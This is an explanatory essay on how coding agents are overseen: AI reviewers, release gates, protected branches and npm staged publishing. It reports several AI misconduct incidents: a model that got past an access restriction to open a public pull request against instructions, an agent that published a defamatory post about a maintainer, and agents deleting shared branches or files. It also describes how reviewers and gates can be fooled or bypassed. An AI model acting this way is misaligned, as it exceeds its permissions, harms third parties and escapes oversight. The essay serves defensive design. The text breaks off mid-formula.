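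The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because users would soon go back to turning off the checks if the reviewer blocked one harmless call in twelve.

Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate on overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

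In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. In some cases it inferred approval from a request for the broader task. One user, for example, had said "clean up the PR", which does not mention overwriting the branch's history. In other cases the user had approved only a similar action earlier. Anthropic found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

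Other weaknesses have been easier to reduce. The testing company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate across the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Because Apollo built these attacks to find failures, 7 percent is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal work.

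### Auto-review in Codex

Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox go to the user by default. With Auto-review turned on, they go to a separate Codex agent, which approves or denies each one and gives a reason.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

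OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. *Auto-review* lists its inputs as user messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs. The reviewer does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, though it can make read-only checks. It could use the tool outputs to find out where the name "abc123" came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have planted and the agent's justifications for its own actions. Neither company has published a test of the two designs with the same model and the same actions, so it is unclear which is better.

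Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on artificial cases and found that it denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection. The injection figure covers attacks that run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2 percent when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer mostly allowed those additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

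Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Error rates are easier to compare as counts. Suppose that 10,000 actions reach a reviewer and 10 of them are dangerous. The figure of 10 is an assumption, since neither company has published how common dangerous actions are. The expected results are:

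| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answering prompts | 13.6% | 1.4 | up to about 300 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93.4% | 9.3 | 849 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 8.3 | 40 |
| Auto-review | 90.3% | 9.0 | up to about 90 |

For auto mode, the last column is the 9,990 harmless actions multiplied by the measured rate of false blocks. For the person and Auto-review, only overall refusal rates exist, 3 percent and 0.9 percent. Their counts are upper limits, because some of those refusals were presumably correct and a user may also refuse a harmless command after changing their mind.

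Each catch rate in the table comes from a different test, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers. The testers reviewed clearly dangerous commands, auto mode was tested on real mistakes by an agent trying to help, and OpenAI generated its own cases. On the testers' commands, auto mode would have caught 8.9 of the 10. The false-block rates also come from each company's own staff and would differ elsewhere.

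The share of blocks that are mistakes depends heavily on how rare dangerous actions are. With both stages, auto mode blocks about 48 actions, of which 8 are dangerous. If only 1 action in the 10,000 were dangerous, it would still block about 40 harmless ones, so nearly every block would be a mistake. These mistakes are tolerable because a block usually makes the agent try once more rather than stopping the session. Under the original assumption, one or two dangerous actions still go ahead, and the harm they do depends on what the sandbox and the agent's credentials allow.

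### Whether a reviewer follows authorization

A reviewer could score well on tests like these by learning that certain commands are usually bad, but real authorization depends on the circumstances of each action. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager withdraws it.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test around this point with 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation and four sets of evidence about who had authorized it. Two sets made the operation lawful and two made it forbidden, so a reviewer that always gave the same answer would be wrong half the time. Three security specialists labelled the cases independently and agreed on 186 of 200. The main test used 40 scenarios, giving 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests.

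Of the eight reviewers, two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 requests correctly. Nvidia's Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden requests. Qwen3Guard allowed 72, but it checks whether content is harmful, not whether a request is authorized. Jing and colleagues included it as a control to show that these are different tasks.

They also separated correct denials from failed reviews. In one run, a smaller Qwen model had to fill in a structured form. It let none of the 80 forbidden requests through, but 58 of those blocks happened because it failed to produce a readable answer, and it completed only 10 of the 80 lawful requests. When software forced the answer into the right format, the model still let no forbidden request through and completed 71 lawful ones. Counting only blocked forbidden requests would not have shown this difference.

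Adding a second reviewer can make the overall results worse. On another 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. Requiring Safeguard's approval too prevented that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

Jing and colleagues did not test auto mode or Auto-review. Each of their cases was a single decision with the policy and evidence set out in full, which may explain why two models made no mistakes on the main test. Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, has to infer consent from remarks scattered through a working session. If that is the hard part, a written task contract would help the reviewer as well as the agent, because it would replace "clean up the PR" with a list of permitted steps.

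### What the text of a command leaves out

A reviewer that knows exactly what an agent is authorized to do still needs to know what each action will do. The command `make clean` normally deletes files that a program can rebuild, but each project defines the command in its own file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the command deletes only rebuildable files in one and the source code and its history in the other. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

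Their system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report and gives it to a reviewing model along with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

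Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command hid a destructive tool, harm occurred in 7.8 percent with Caper and in at least 35.3 percent with each of the others. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1 percent of these. In a more varied set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent with Caper and in at least 14.8 percent with each of the others.

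The tests favour Caper to some extent, since its developers built the set of hidden tools. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so they did not test the product as Anthropic ships it. Each system attempted each task once. Running a command in advance works only for effects that stay inside the container. In the package example, it could show what the agent's test script does, but an upload to npm would appear only as an attempted connection.

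### Claude Code and Codex under the same attacks

Trajectory Labs ran the only direct comparison of the two products' reviewers, which Anthropic commissioned. Injection attacks sometimes got past Auto-review but never past auto mode. The runs without any reviewer suggest an explanation for this difference other than auto mode being the better reviewer.

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without review, so auto mode could not have reduced the number of successful attacks by much. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from about 137 in 720 attempts to about 42, a drop of roughly 70 percent. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence about the models than about their reviewers.

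Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't designed for any of the tested models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models ran at least one step lower, so the difference in settings should not have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

### One model judging another

A classifier may share the faults of the agent it reviews. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model that usually judges another Claude model, and Auto-review is a Codex agent that judges Codex. If both misread an ambiguous request in the same way, the review adds little. Two models from one company are also less independent than two people with different jobs, which weakens the separation of duties.

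An attacker can also target the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the researchers do not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

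Both companies reply that the realistic alternative is a person who has stopped reading the requests. The tester study supports them, despite its limits. Even if people actually caught dangerous commands at three times the rate Anthropic measured, the classifier would still have caught more than twice as many. The reviewer's narrow job also makes it somewhat independent of the agent, which has to finish the task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle. Anthropic strengthens that separation by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer.

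This reply is convincing for the routine commands that make up most of a session. It is much weaker for the few actions with serious consequences, because a person who expects one important question a day is likely to consider it more carefully than someone who has just clicked through 50 trivial ones. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

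A high catch rate also leaves open who is responsible for an approved action. If the maintainer lets a classifier approve a push that exposes private data, the people affected will still hold the maintainer responsible, even though the maintainer may never have known there was a decision to make.

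## Release gates before publication

Even if a reviewer judges every command in the package example correctly, the new version could still reach npm without anyone deciding to release it. For instance, merging a pull request may start a program that builds and uploads the package. A release gate requires a decision at that point, and the agent cannot make it on its own authority.

### The four conditions

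A checkpoint has to meet four conditions to work as a release gate. The maintainer can test each of them on a disposable project:

| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot satisfy the gate itself. | The agent approves its own release with a credential it has found. | Tell the agent to approve a harmless release with the credentials it has. The attempt should fail. |
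| The approval covers the exact artifact that will go out. | The maintainer approves one version of the parser, and a later edit goes out under the same approval. | Change one line after the approval. The gate should require a new one. |
| The reviewer sees enough to refuse. | The maintainer sees a version number and a button. | Add an obvious fault, such as a stray file. The reviewer should be able to find it in what the gate shows. |
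| No other route leads out. | An old token uploads the package straight to npm. | List every credential and automated job that can publish, and try each one that should fail. |

The reviewer can be a person or a program. A company might let a program release translations that pass a fixed set of checks. A person is usually better for an npm release, because the decision depends on things outside the code, such as whether other people's software relies on the old behaviour.

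A project can require automated tests to pass before a release, but someone still has to decide whether the work should be public. The tests check whether software behaves in certain ways, so an agent's work could pass all of them even if the agent had copied a customer's real records into a test file.

An approval prompt covers one tool call. The prompt for `gh pr create`, for example, shows the command but may not show the changed lines. An approval prompt could serve as a release gate if it showed the artifact and nothing could be published without its approval. Most current prompts don't meet both conditions.

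Review after release can shorten the time a fault stays public, but other people may already have copies by the time it starts. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* mentions that pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, waits by default before installing very new releases. This allows more time for review, but it helps only pnpm's users, and only if someone examines the release during the wait.

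### Protected branches

On GitHub, a maintainer can protect the main branch so that changes enter it only through an approved pull request. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the available rules, and several of those that matter most for agents are optional.

On GitHub, approvals have to come from accounts with write access. A project can also require approval of the latest changes from someone other than the person who pushed them. GitHub distinguishes people only by their accounts, so this rule separates the agent from the maintainer only if the agent has its own account.

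Any person or program with write access can report that a required check has passed, unless an administrator names the one app whose reports GitHub should accept. GitHub also counts a skipped check towards the requirement. An agent with write access might therefore meet the requirement without running the tests. The package scope avoids this problem because the agent can write only to its own copy of the repository.

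An approval can also remain in place after the code changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an industry group for open-source security, warns that a developer could get one version approved and then push another. An attacker could use the same gap to add dangerous code just before the merge. With the setting to dismiss outdated approvals on, GitHub records the changes at the time of approval and cancels the approval if they later differ. A new commit or a change to the main branch can trigger this.

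By default, these rules do not apply to administrators. A CLI agent that can use the maintainer's credential gets the same exemption and could push to the protected branch without approval.

Pull requests can also provide a way around the gate. Many projects test each pull request with GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. These jobs run the new code, sometimes on a machine that holds the project's secrets. GitHub says its Copilot coding agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, and that by default the jobs on those requests do not run until a person clicks a button.

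Requiring approval before GitHub Actions workflows run slows Copilot coding agent down, because it gets no test results until someone approves the run. A setting announced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) therefore lets administrators remove the requirement. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. If one of those secrets is an npm token, the code could publish a release from a test job before anyone reviews its pull request.

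### Separating the request from the write

Instead of reviewing what an agent does with write access, a project can give it none. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, works this way. GitHub's engineers designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. A run goes through these steps:

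1. The workflow's author lists the kinds of write the agent may request, such as opening an issue or a pull request. GitHub calls these safe outputs.
2. The agent starts in its own container with read-only access to the project on GitHub. A firewall limits its internet access. Separate containers hold the tokens for the model and other services, so the agent never has them.
3. When the agent wants to change something on GitHub, it submits a structured request. The system stores the request and returns an identifier, but nothing on GitHub changes yet.
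4. The agent finishes and exits.
5. Ordinary software checks the stored requests. It rejects kinds of write that the author did not list, enforces limits on their number (three pull requests in a run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.
6. A separate job carries out the requests that remain. It has only the rights it needs, so a job that opens an issue can write to issues.

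The system also logs network traffic, model calls and tool calls so that someone can reconstruct the run if it goes wrong.

This design meets two of the conditions well. The agent has no credential for writing to GitHub, and it exits before the checks begin, so it cannot alter a request that has passed them. The checks are less useful for judging content. They can recognise text that looks like a password, but a confidential business plan is ordinary prose with no such pattern. GitHub has described the design but has not published figures on how many harmful outputs the checks stop.

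The separation is not the same as human approval. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* states that configured outputs may publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on the configuration and any other rules that apply. One experimental output merges a pull request after such rules pass. Another approves a pending job, so an agent could request the approval that a person would otherwise give by clicking a button. If the workflow's author lists no outputs, the system lets the agent open one issue per run. In a public repository, that issue is published without anyone having to read it first.

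A workflow author who wants a person to decide what gets merged can limit the agent to requesting pull requests and protect the main branch. The pull request is still visible before anyone has reviewed it, so this arrangement suits private repositories better than public ones. A preview mode, which shows what the system would do without doing it, is useful for testing the setup.

### Staged publishing on npm

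Reviewers approve source code in a pull request, but people who install the package receive a file built from that code, which may contain something the reviewers never saw. Until May 2026, an automated job that published to npm made this file available immediately.

On May 22, GitHub released staged publishing to everyone. An automated job can now upload a package to a waiting area, where the public cannot install it. A maintainer can list the waiting packages, download one and inspect it. To release the package, the maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the usual login. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining this with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token from one particular automated job, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one.

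Which uploads have to wait depends on the credential. npm gives the following rules:

| Credential | Staging a package | Publishing it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token that can skip 2FA | Allowed | Allowed if the package's settings permit it |
| Long-lived token that cannot skip 2FA | Allowed | Requires 2FA |
| Token from a maintainer's login session | Allowed | Requires 2FA |
| Short-lived token from trusted publishing | Allowed if the configuration permits it | Allowed if the configuration permits it |

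Approving a staged package always requires 2FA, and the short-lived tokens cannot approve one. An agent that took over the automated job could therefore stage a bad version but not release it. This protection depends on where the maintainer keeps the second factor. Maintainers can approve packages from the command line, so a CLI agent that could read the one-time codes on the same laptop might approve the package itself. GitHub advises maintainers to approve from a trusted device.

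The approval applies to a particular uploaded file. The uploader also chooses the package's tag, such as `latest`, which determines whether people get this version when they don't ask for a specific one. Nobody can change the tag after staging, so a maintainer who wants a different one has to reject the package and stage it again.

A maintainer can approve a staged package without downloading the file, and so may miss a reason to refuse it. npm's site shows the package's name, version, publisher and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. According to npm, GitHub is also introducing a way to approve up to 100 packages with a single 2FA challenge. npm describes the purpose of staging as "proof-of-presence", and 2FA is strong evidence that a person was present, but it doesn't show that they examined the files they approved.

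### The other ways to publish on npm

Staged publishing supplements npm's older methods, so a maintainer can still publish a package normally while another version is waiting for approval. npm warns that the feature does not make an account more secure unless maintainers also block the other ways to publish.

GitHub made two changes in 2026 that help with this, and it plans a third for 2027:

- Since July 31, tokens that skip 2FA can no longer change a package's maintainers, access rules or trusted publishing settings. Previously, someone with a leaked token could use it to create new tokens or add a maintainer, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains. In effect, they could rewrite the rules of the gate.
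- In September, GitHub made staging the default for trusted publishing, so a maintainer has to turn on direct publishing separately for each configuration. Maintainers had been able to choose a stage-only setting since May.
- Around January 2027, tokens that skip 2FA will lose the ability to publish directly, under the plan in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). They will still be able to stage packages.

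The September update also allowed several trusted publishing configurations for one package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* explains that npm accepts an upload if it matches any one of them. If a maintainer adds a stage-only configuration but forgets to remove an older one that allows direct publishing, the older one still works. The maintainer therefore has to check the whole list to confirm that no configuration allows direct publishing.

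InfoQ collected early reactions to staged publishing. The security researcher Adnan Khan urged all npm publishers to turn it on and argued that it would have stopped Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News called it a "band aid" that would harm security in the long run. Another replied that it removes a whole class of attacks in which someone takes over an automated job. Other commenters pointed out that it helps only if maintainers use it and asked whether npm should enforce it by default. A Reddit user described it as a "reduction in spread rate" rather than a cure.

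The passage InfoQ quoted contains no argument for the claim of long-term harm. The point about adoption is stronger. The change planned for January will force many projects to move, but maintainers will still be able to allow direct publishing from a trusted job. Staging also can't protect a package from a maintainer who approves staged releases without checking them.

### The date fix from branch to registry

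The maintainer in the package example can combine a protected branch with staged publishing. The agent has its own GitHub account and no npm credential. The maintainer works alone and leaves administrators exempt from the branch rules because nobody else can approve the maintainer's changes. It is therefore essential to keep the maintainer's GitHub credential away from the agent, which could use it to bypass those rules.

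The release then goes as follows:

1. The agent's work passes the four success checks in the task contract, and the agent asks to push its branch. If its copy of the repository is public, anyone can see the branch after the push, so the maintainer reads the changed lines before allowing it.
2. The agent opens the pull request after a second approval. The maintainer confirms that only the three permitted files have changed, then lets the automated tests run.
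3. The maintainer approves the pull request. If the agent pushes another commit, the approval lapses and the maintainer has to look again.
4. The maintainer merges the pull request and raises the version number.
5. An automated job builds the package from the main branch and stages it on npm, using a short-lived token that cannot publish directly.
6. npm scans the package for malware and disables the approval button until the scan finishes.
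7. The maintainer downloads the staged file, compares its contents with the merged code and runs the New York date test on it.
8. The maintainer approves the release with 2FA, using a phone that the agent cannot reach. The new version becomes public.

The decisions at steps 3 and 8 concern different artifacts. The maintainer can see in the pull request that the parser has changed correctly, but the staged file could still contain a forgotten settings file or code that a dependency added during the build. For a package with no build step, the two artifacts are nearly identical and the second check takes a minute.

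The test job in step 2 must not have access to anything that can publish. The maintainer can arrange this by keeping publishing in a separate job that runs only on the main branch, and by removing any npm tokens left over from before staging.

### A pull request that closed but did not disappear

The agent in the package example may open a pull request once its work is ready, but in a case at OpenAI, the user had ruled out a pull request. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

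OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions tell participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It got past a restriction meant to prevent outside access and opened a public pull request. Because of this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model until it had added safeguards.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it and used the method. Six successive record submissions, which lowered the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the pull request. Another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, made one of the six during an evaluation by the company Prime Intellect, after finding the pull request and building on the method.

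Closing the pull request ended the submission, but people who had read it still knew the idea. The consequences here were mild, and the contest arguably benefited. If the pull request had contained a customer's medical records, closing it would not have removed copies that others had already made.

A release gate is most valuable for outputs that nobody can correct or cancel after publication, such as a private fact or an unpublished discovery. It is less necessary when a mistake can be fixed later, as with a typo in a changelog. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which makes every copy useless. A maintainer who has released a faulty package can publish a corrected version, though some users will keep the old one.

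The case also shows that naming a destination only in an instruction is not always enough. The model had two conflicting statements about where to send its results and chose the wrong one. OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on the pull request when they met the restriction. As models become more persistent, a project that relies on agents giving up will need a firmer control, such as denying the agent access to any GitHub account that can open pull requests.

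### Why the destination is part of the decision

The same output can be harmless in one place and damaging in another. For example, the internal report that Claude tried to put on a public code-sharing site had the same text as the failed upload to the company's own drive, so a reviewer who looked only at the text would have had no reason to refuse.

Anthropic has since described a check that auto mode runs before a push or a pull request. It determines whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted, and gives the result to the classifier. The classifier also has rules about which secrets and confidential information may go where. It can therefore allow a push to the team's private repository and block the same push to a public one. The decision is still a model's judgement and will sometimes be wrong.

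A stricter approach is to let the agent write the text but set the destination in the workflow's configuration. In GitHub's safe outputs, the workflow's author can specify the repository where issues will appear or list the few that are allowed. For Linear, a work-tracking service, the author can name the exact item on which the agent may comment. With the destination fixed, an agent whose first upload failed would have nowhere else to put the report and would have to tell the user about the failure.

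A fixed destination needs checking too. A private repository can later become public, along with everything agents have written in it, and a shared drive may have more readers than its name suggests. An approval should therefore specify the audience, such as "the finance team", as well as the destination.

### Posts, emails and research papers

Agents also publish prose, and a false statement about a person can do harm even when no code is faulty. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). The post, about 1,100 words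 long, accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping", and he disputed some of its claims (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1373*).

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement reproduced in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied asking for the attack or reading the post before it was published.

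Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is that the post went up eight hours into a continuous 59-hour run of activity, which he found from the account's records.

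The operator ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. This did not protect the people the agent wrote about, because publishing on the blog was part of its assigned work. The operator wanted the blog as a convenient way to follow what the agent was doing. A private log would have served that purpose equally well, and the operator could have chosen which entries to make public.

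A gate of this kind works only if the person in charge of it is willing to refuse publication. If Shambaugh's 20 percent case is true, the operator would have approved the post. Matplotlib's own gate kept the agent's code out, but the project had no control over what the agent published elsewhere.

A later correction could not easily undo the post's effects. The agent published an apology, but the original stayed up, and the operator let the agent run for six more days, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later retracted the article.

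The invented quotations show why a reviewer of prose needs more than the finished text. A fabricated quotation reads just like a real one, so an editor can catch it only by comparing it with the source. The four conditions apply to other kinds of writing in a similar way:

| Output | What the approval must cover | What the reviewer needs for comparison | Other routes to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog or social media post | The text, the images and the account that will publish them | A source for each claim about a person | Comments, replies and pull request messages |
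| Email | The text, the attachments and every recipient | The message it answers and the facts it relies on | Calendar invitations, shared documents and forwarding rules |
| Research paper | The final file, the list of authors and any accompanying data | The data, the code and the record of each experiment | Public code repositories and posts announcing the result |

The simplest gate for email is an account in which the agent can write drafts but cannot send them. The person who presses "send" should see the recipients in full, because even a routine reply can disclose confidential information if it goes to the wrong address. If someone changes the draft or adds a recipient after approval, the approval should lapse, as it does for code on a protected branch.

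A research paper takes longer to check because the text alone does not show whether the experiments happened as described. The reviewer may need to rerun part of the analysis or trace a number in the abstract back to the data. The final file also needs a last check, because an agent asked to shorten the paper after approval might remove the sentence that states its main limitation.

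## Where a person's approval belongs

In the release described above, the maintainer approves a push, a pull request, a merge and an npm release. In Manual mode, Claude Code would also prompt for approval of most of the commands in between, and the maintainer must decide which requests to consider carefully.

### The argument for a few approvals

The case for asking rarely has three premises:

1. A person's attention is limited, and it falls with each request.
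2. The harm an action can do depends on whether anyone can undo it and whom it reaches.
3. Publication is often the last point at which an error is cheap to withdraw.

If these are true, a person should approve four things:

| Moment | Decision in the package example | Reason to ask here |
|---|---|---|
| The contract or plan | Whether the contract describes the right bug, files and success conditions | A wrong goal wastes all the work that follows. |
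| A wider scope | Whether the agent may edit a fourth file | The maintainer agreed to a task that touched three. |
| An irreversible act | Whether to delete a branch that has no other copy | Nobody can restore it. |
| Publication | Whether the pull request, and later the npm release, should go out | Strangers can copy it at once. |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends approval for every irreversible action and more scrutiny for actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a wider move towards "graduated autonomy", in which operators choose the form of oversight to suit a task's length and stakes.

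### Whether fewer requests bring better attention

The best evidence that attention falls is Anthropic's tester study, in which people caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out what such a decline would mean for a system that chooses which actions to send to a person. In this model, the reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

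r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it levels off at 20 percent after 65. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the 64 percent that a language model had scored as riskiest, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, including those the reviewer never saw. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline. But if people tire in roughly this way, asking them to review every action is less safe than asking them to review only the riskiest ones.

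Yan's study of people supervising a simulated assistant suggests that reducing the number of prompts may help less than expected. One group of 35 participants set standing rules before the assistant started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6 percent for the people who answered every prompt. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

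Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this does not contradict the tester study. Yan also recruited extra people for only the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. Still, removing more than a third of the prompts did not make people more careful with the rest.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that practitioners' scrutiny varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. A good approval request should therefore make the consequences clear. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the software company Basware argues that reviewers also need to know why a request has reached them, have time to look at it and be free to refuse.

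### Harm before publication

An agent can destroy something long before it publishes anything. A gate before publication would not have stopped the agent at Anthropic that tried to delete shared branches, because that agent was not releasing any work. It also would not have prevented the damage to users' own files described in the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

This is why irreversible acts need separate approval. They may be rare enough for a person to consider each one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 500 tool calls would include four irreversible ones. This figure is rough, because Claude judged each call in isolation and Anthropic could not always tell real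 actions from simulated ones.

Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a branch is permanent only if nobody has a copy, so a backup makes it easy to undo. A backup is often better than an approval prompt because it works even when the maintainer isn't paying attention.

The sandbox has to keep the secret from leaking. A backup cannot undo a leak, and extra approvals would not prevent one, because the maintainer may never see a prompt that mentions the secret.

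Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, two messages revealed an access code when combined, though neither revealed anything alone. A coding agent might add a dependency, relax a test and change a build command, each for a plausible reason, and produce an unsafe release. Approving every step offers little protection because each prompt shows only one step. A reviewer is more likely to notice the problem by looking at all the changes together.

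In a long task, however, someone who waits until the end to do this may find that most of the work is useless. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for placing checks along the way. When a check reveals a mistake, the user goes back to the last confirmed step, looks for the first error after it and corrects it, and the agent redoes the rest. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, and infrequent ones make each error more expensive to find and repair. The best spacing depends on the chance that a stretch of work contains no error, which is the product of the chances for its steps:

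P(no error in steps i+1 to j) = pᵢ₊₁ × pᵢ₊₂ × … × pⱼ

In one example, five steps have chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85 of being right, so the chance that all five are right is only about 0.32. Once the user has confirmed the third step, the model schedules the next confirmation after the last two have run.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment measured time and preference, not harm. A more reliable agent would also need fewer checks. One check is probably enough for the date fix. The maintainer could look at the new test before the agent edits the parser, so that the agent doesn't waste work fixing the wrong bug.

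Publication can happen gradually. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* points out that a company can give new code to one percent of its users and watch for problems. The maintainer can similarly release the fix under a tag other than `latest` first, so only people who request it get it. A gradual release makes the approval less critical for catching a faulty parser, though not for catching a leaked secret.

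### Rejected plans and rejected commands

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of prompts for single actions, Anthropic reports. This seems to show that people pay more attention to plans. But a rejection rate has two parts:

rejection rate = (share of proposals that are bad × share of those that users catch) + (share that are good × share of those that users refuse anyway)

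Plans may be wrong more often than commands. A plan commits the agent to a whole approach when there may be several reasonable ones, while most commands are routine. Rejecting a plan is also easy because no work has been done yet, and a rejection can be just a way of asking for a change.

Still, a difference in quality cannot easily explain the whole gap. If users caught bad plans only as often as the testers caught dangerous commands, 13.6 percent of the time, they would reject only 13.6 percent of plans even if every plan were bad. To reach 39 percent, users must either catch bad plans much more often or reject many acceptable ones.

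Neither possibility shows that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan. A user sees at once that a plan proposes the wrong feature, but may miss a line near the end about deleting old data. Planting such a line in some plans and counting how many people object would distinguish between the explanations. Until then, the 39 percent is good evidence that people use plan review to steer the work, but weak evidence that they use it to prevent damage. Steering is reason enough to ask for approval at that point, because correcting a plan takes so little work.

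### When a request is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these considerations. Ask a person when

p × d × L > c

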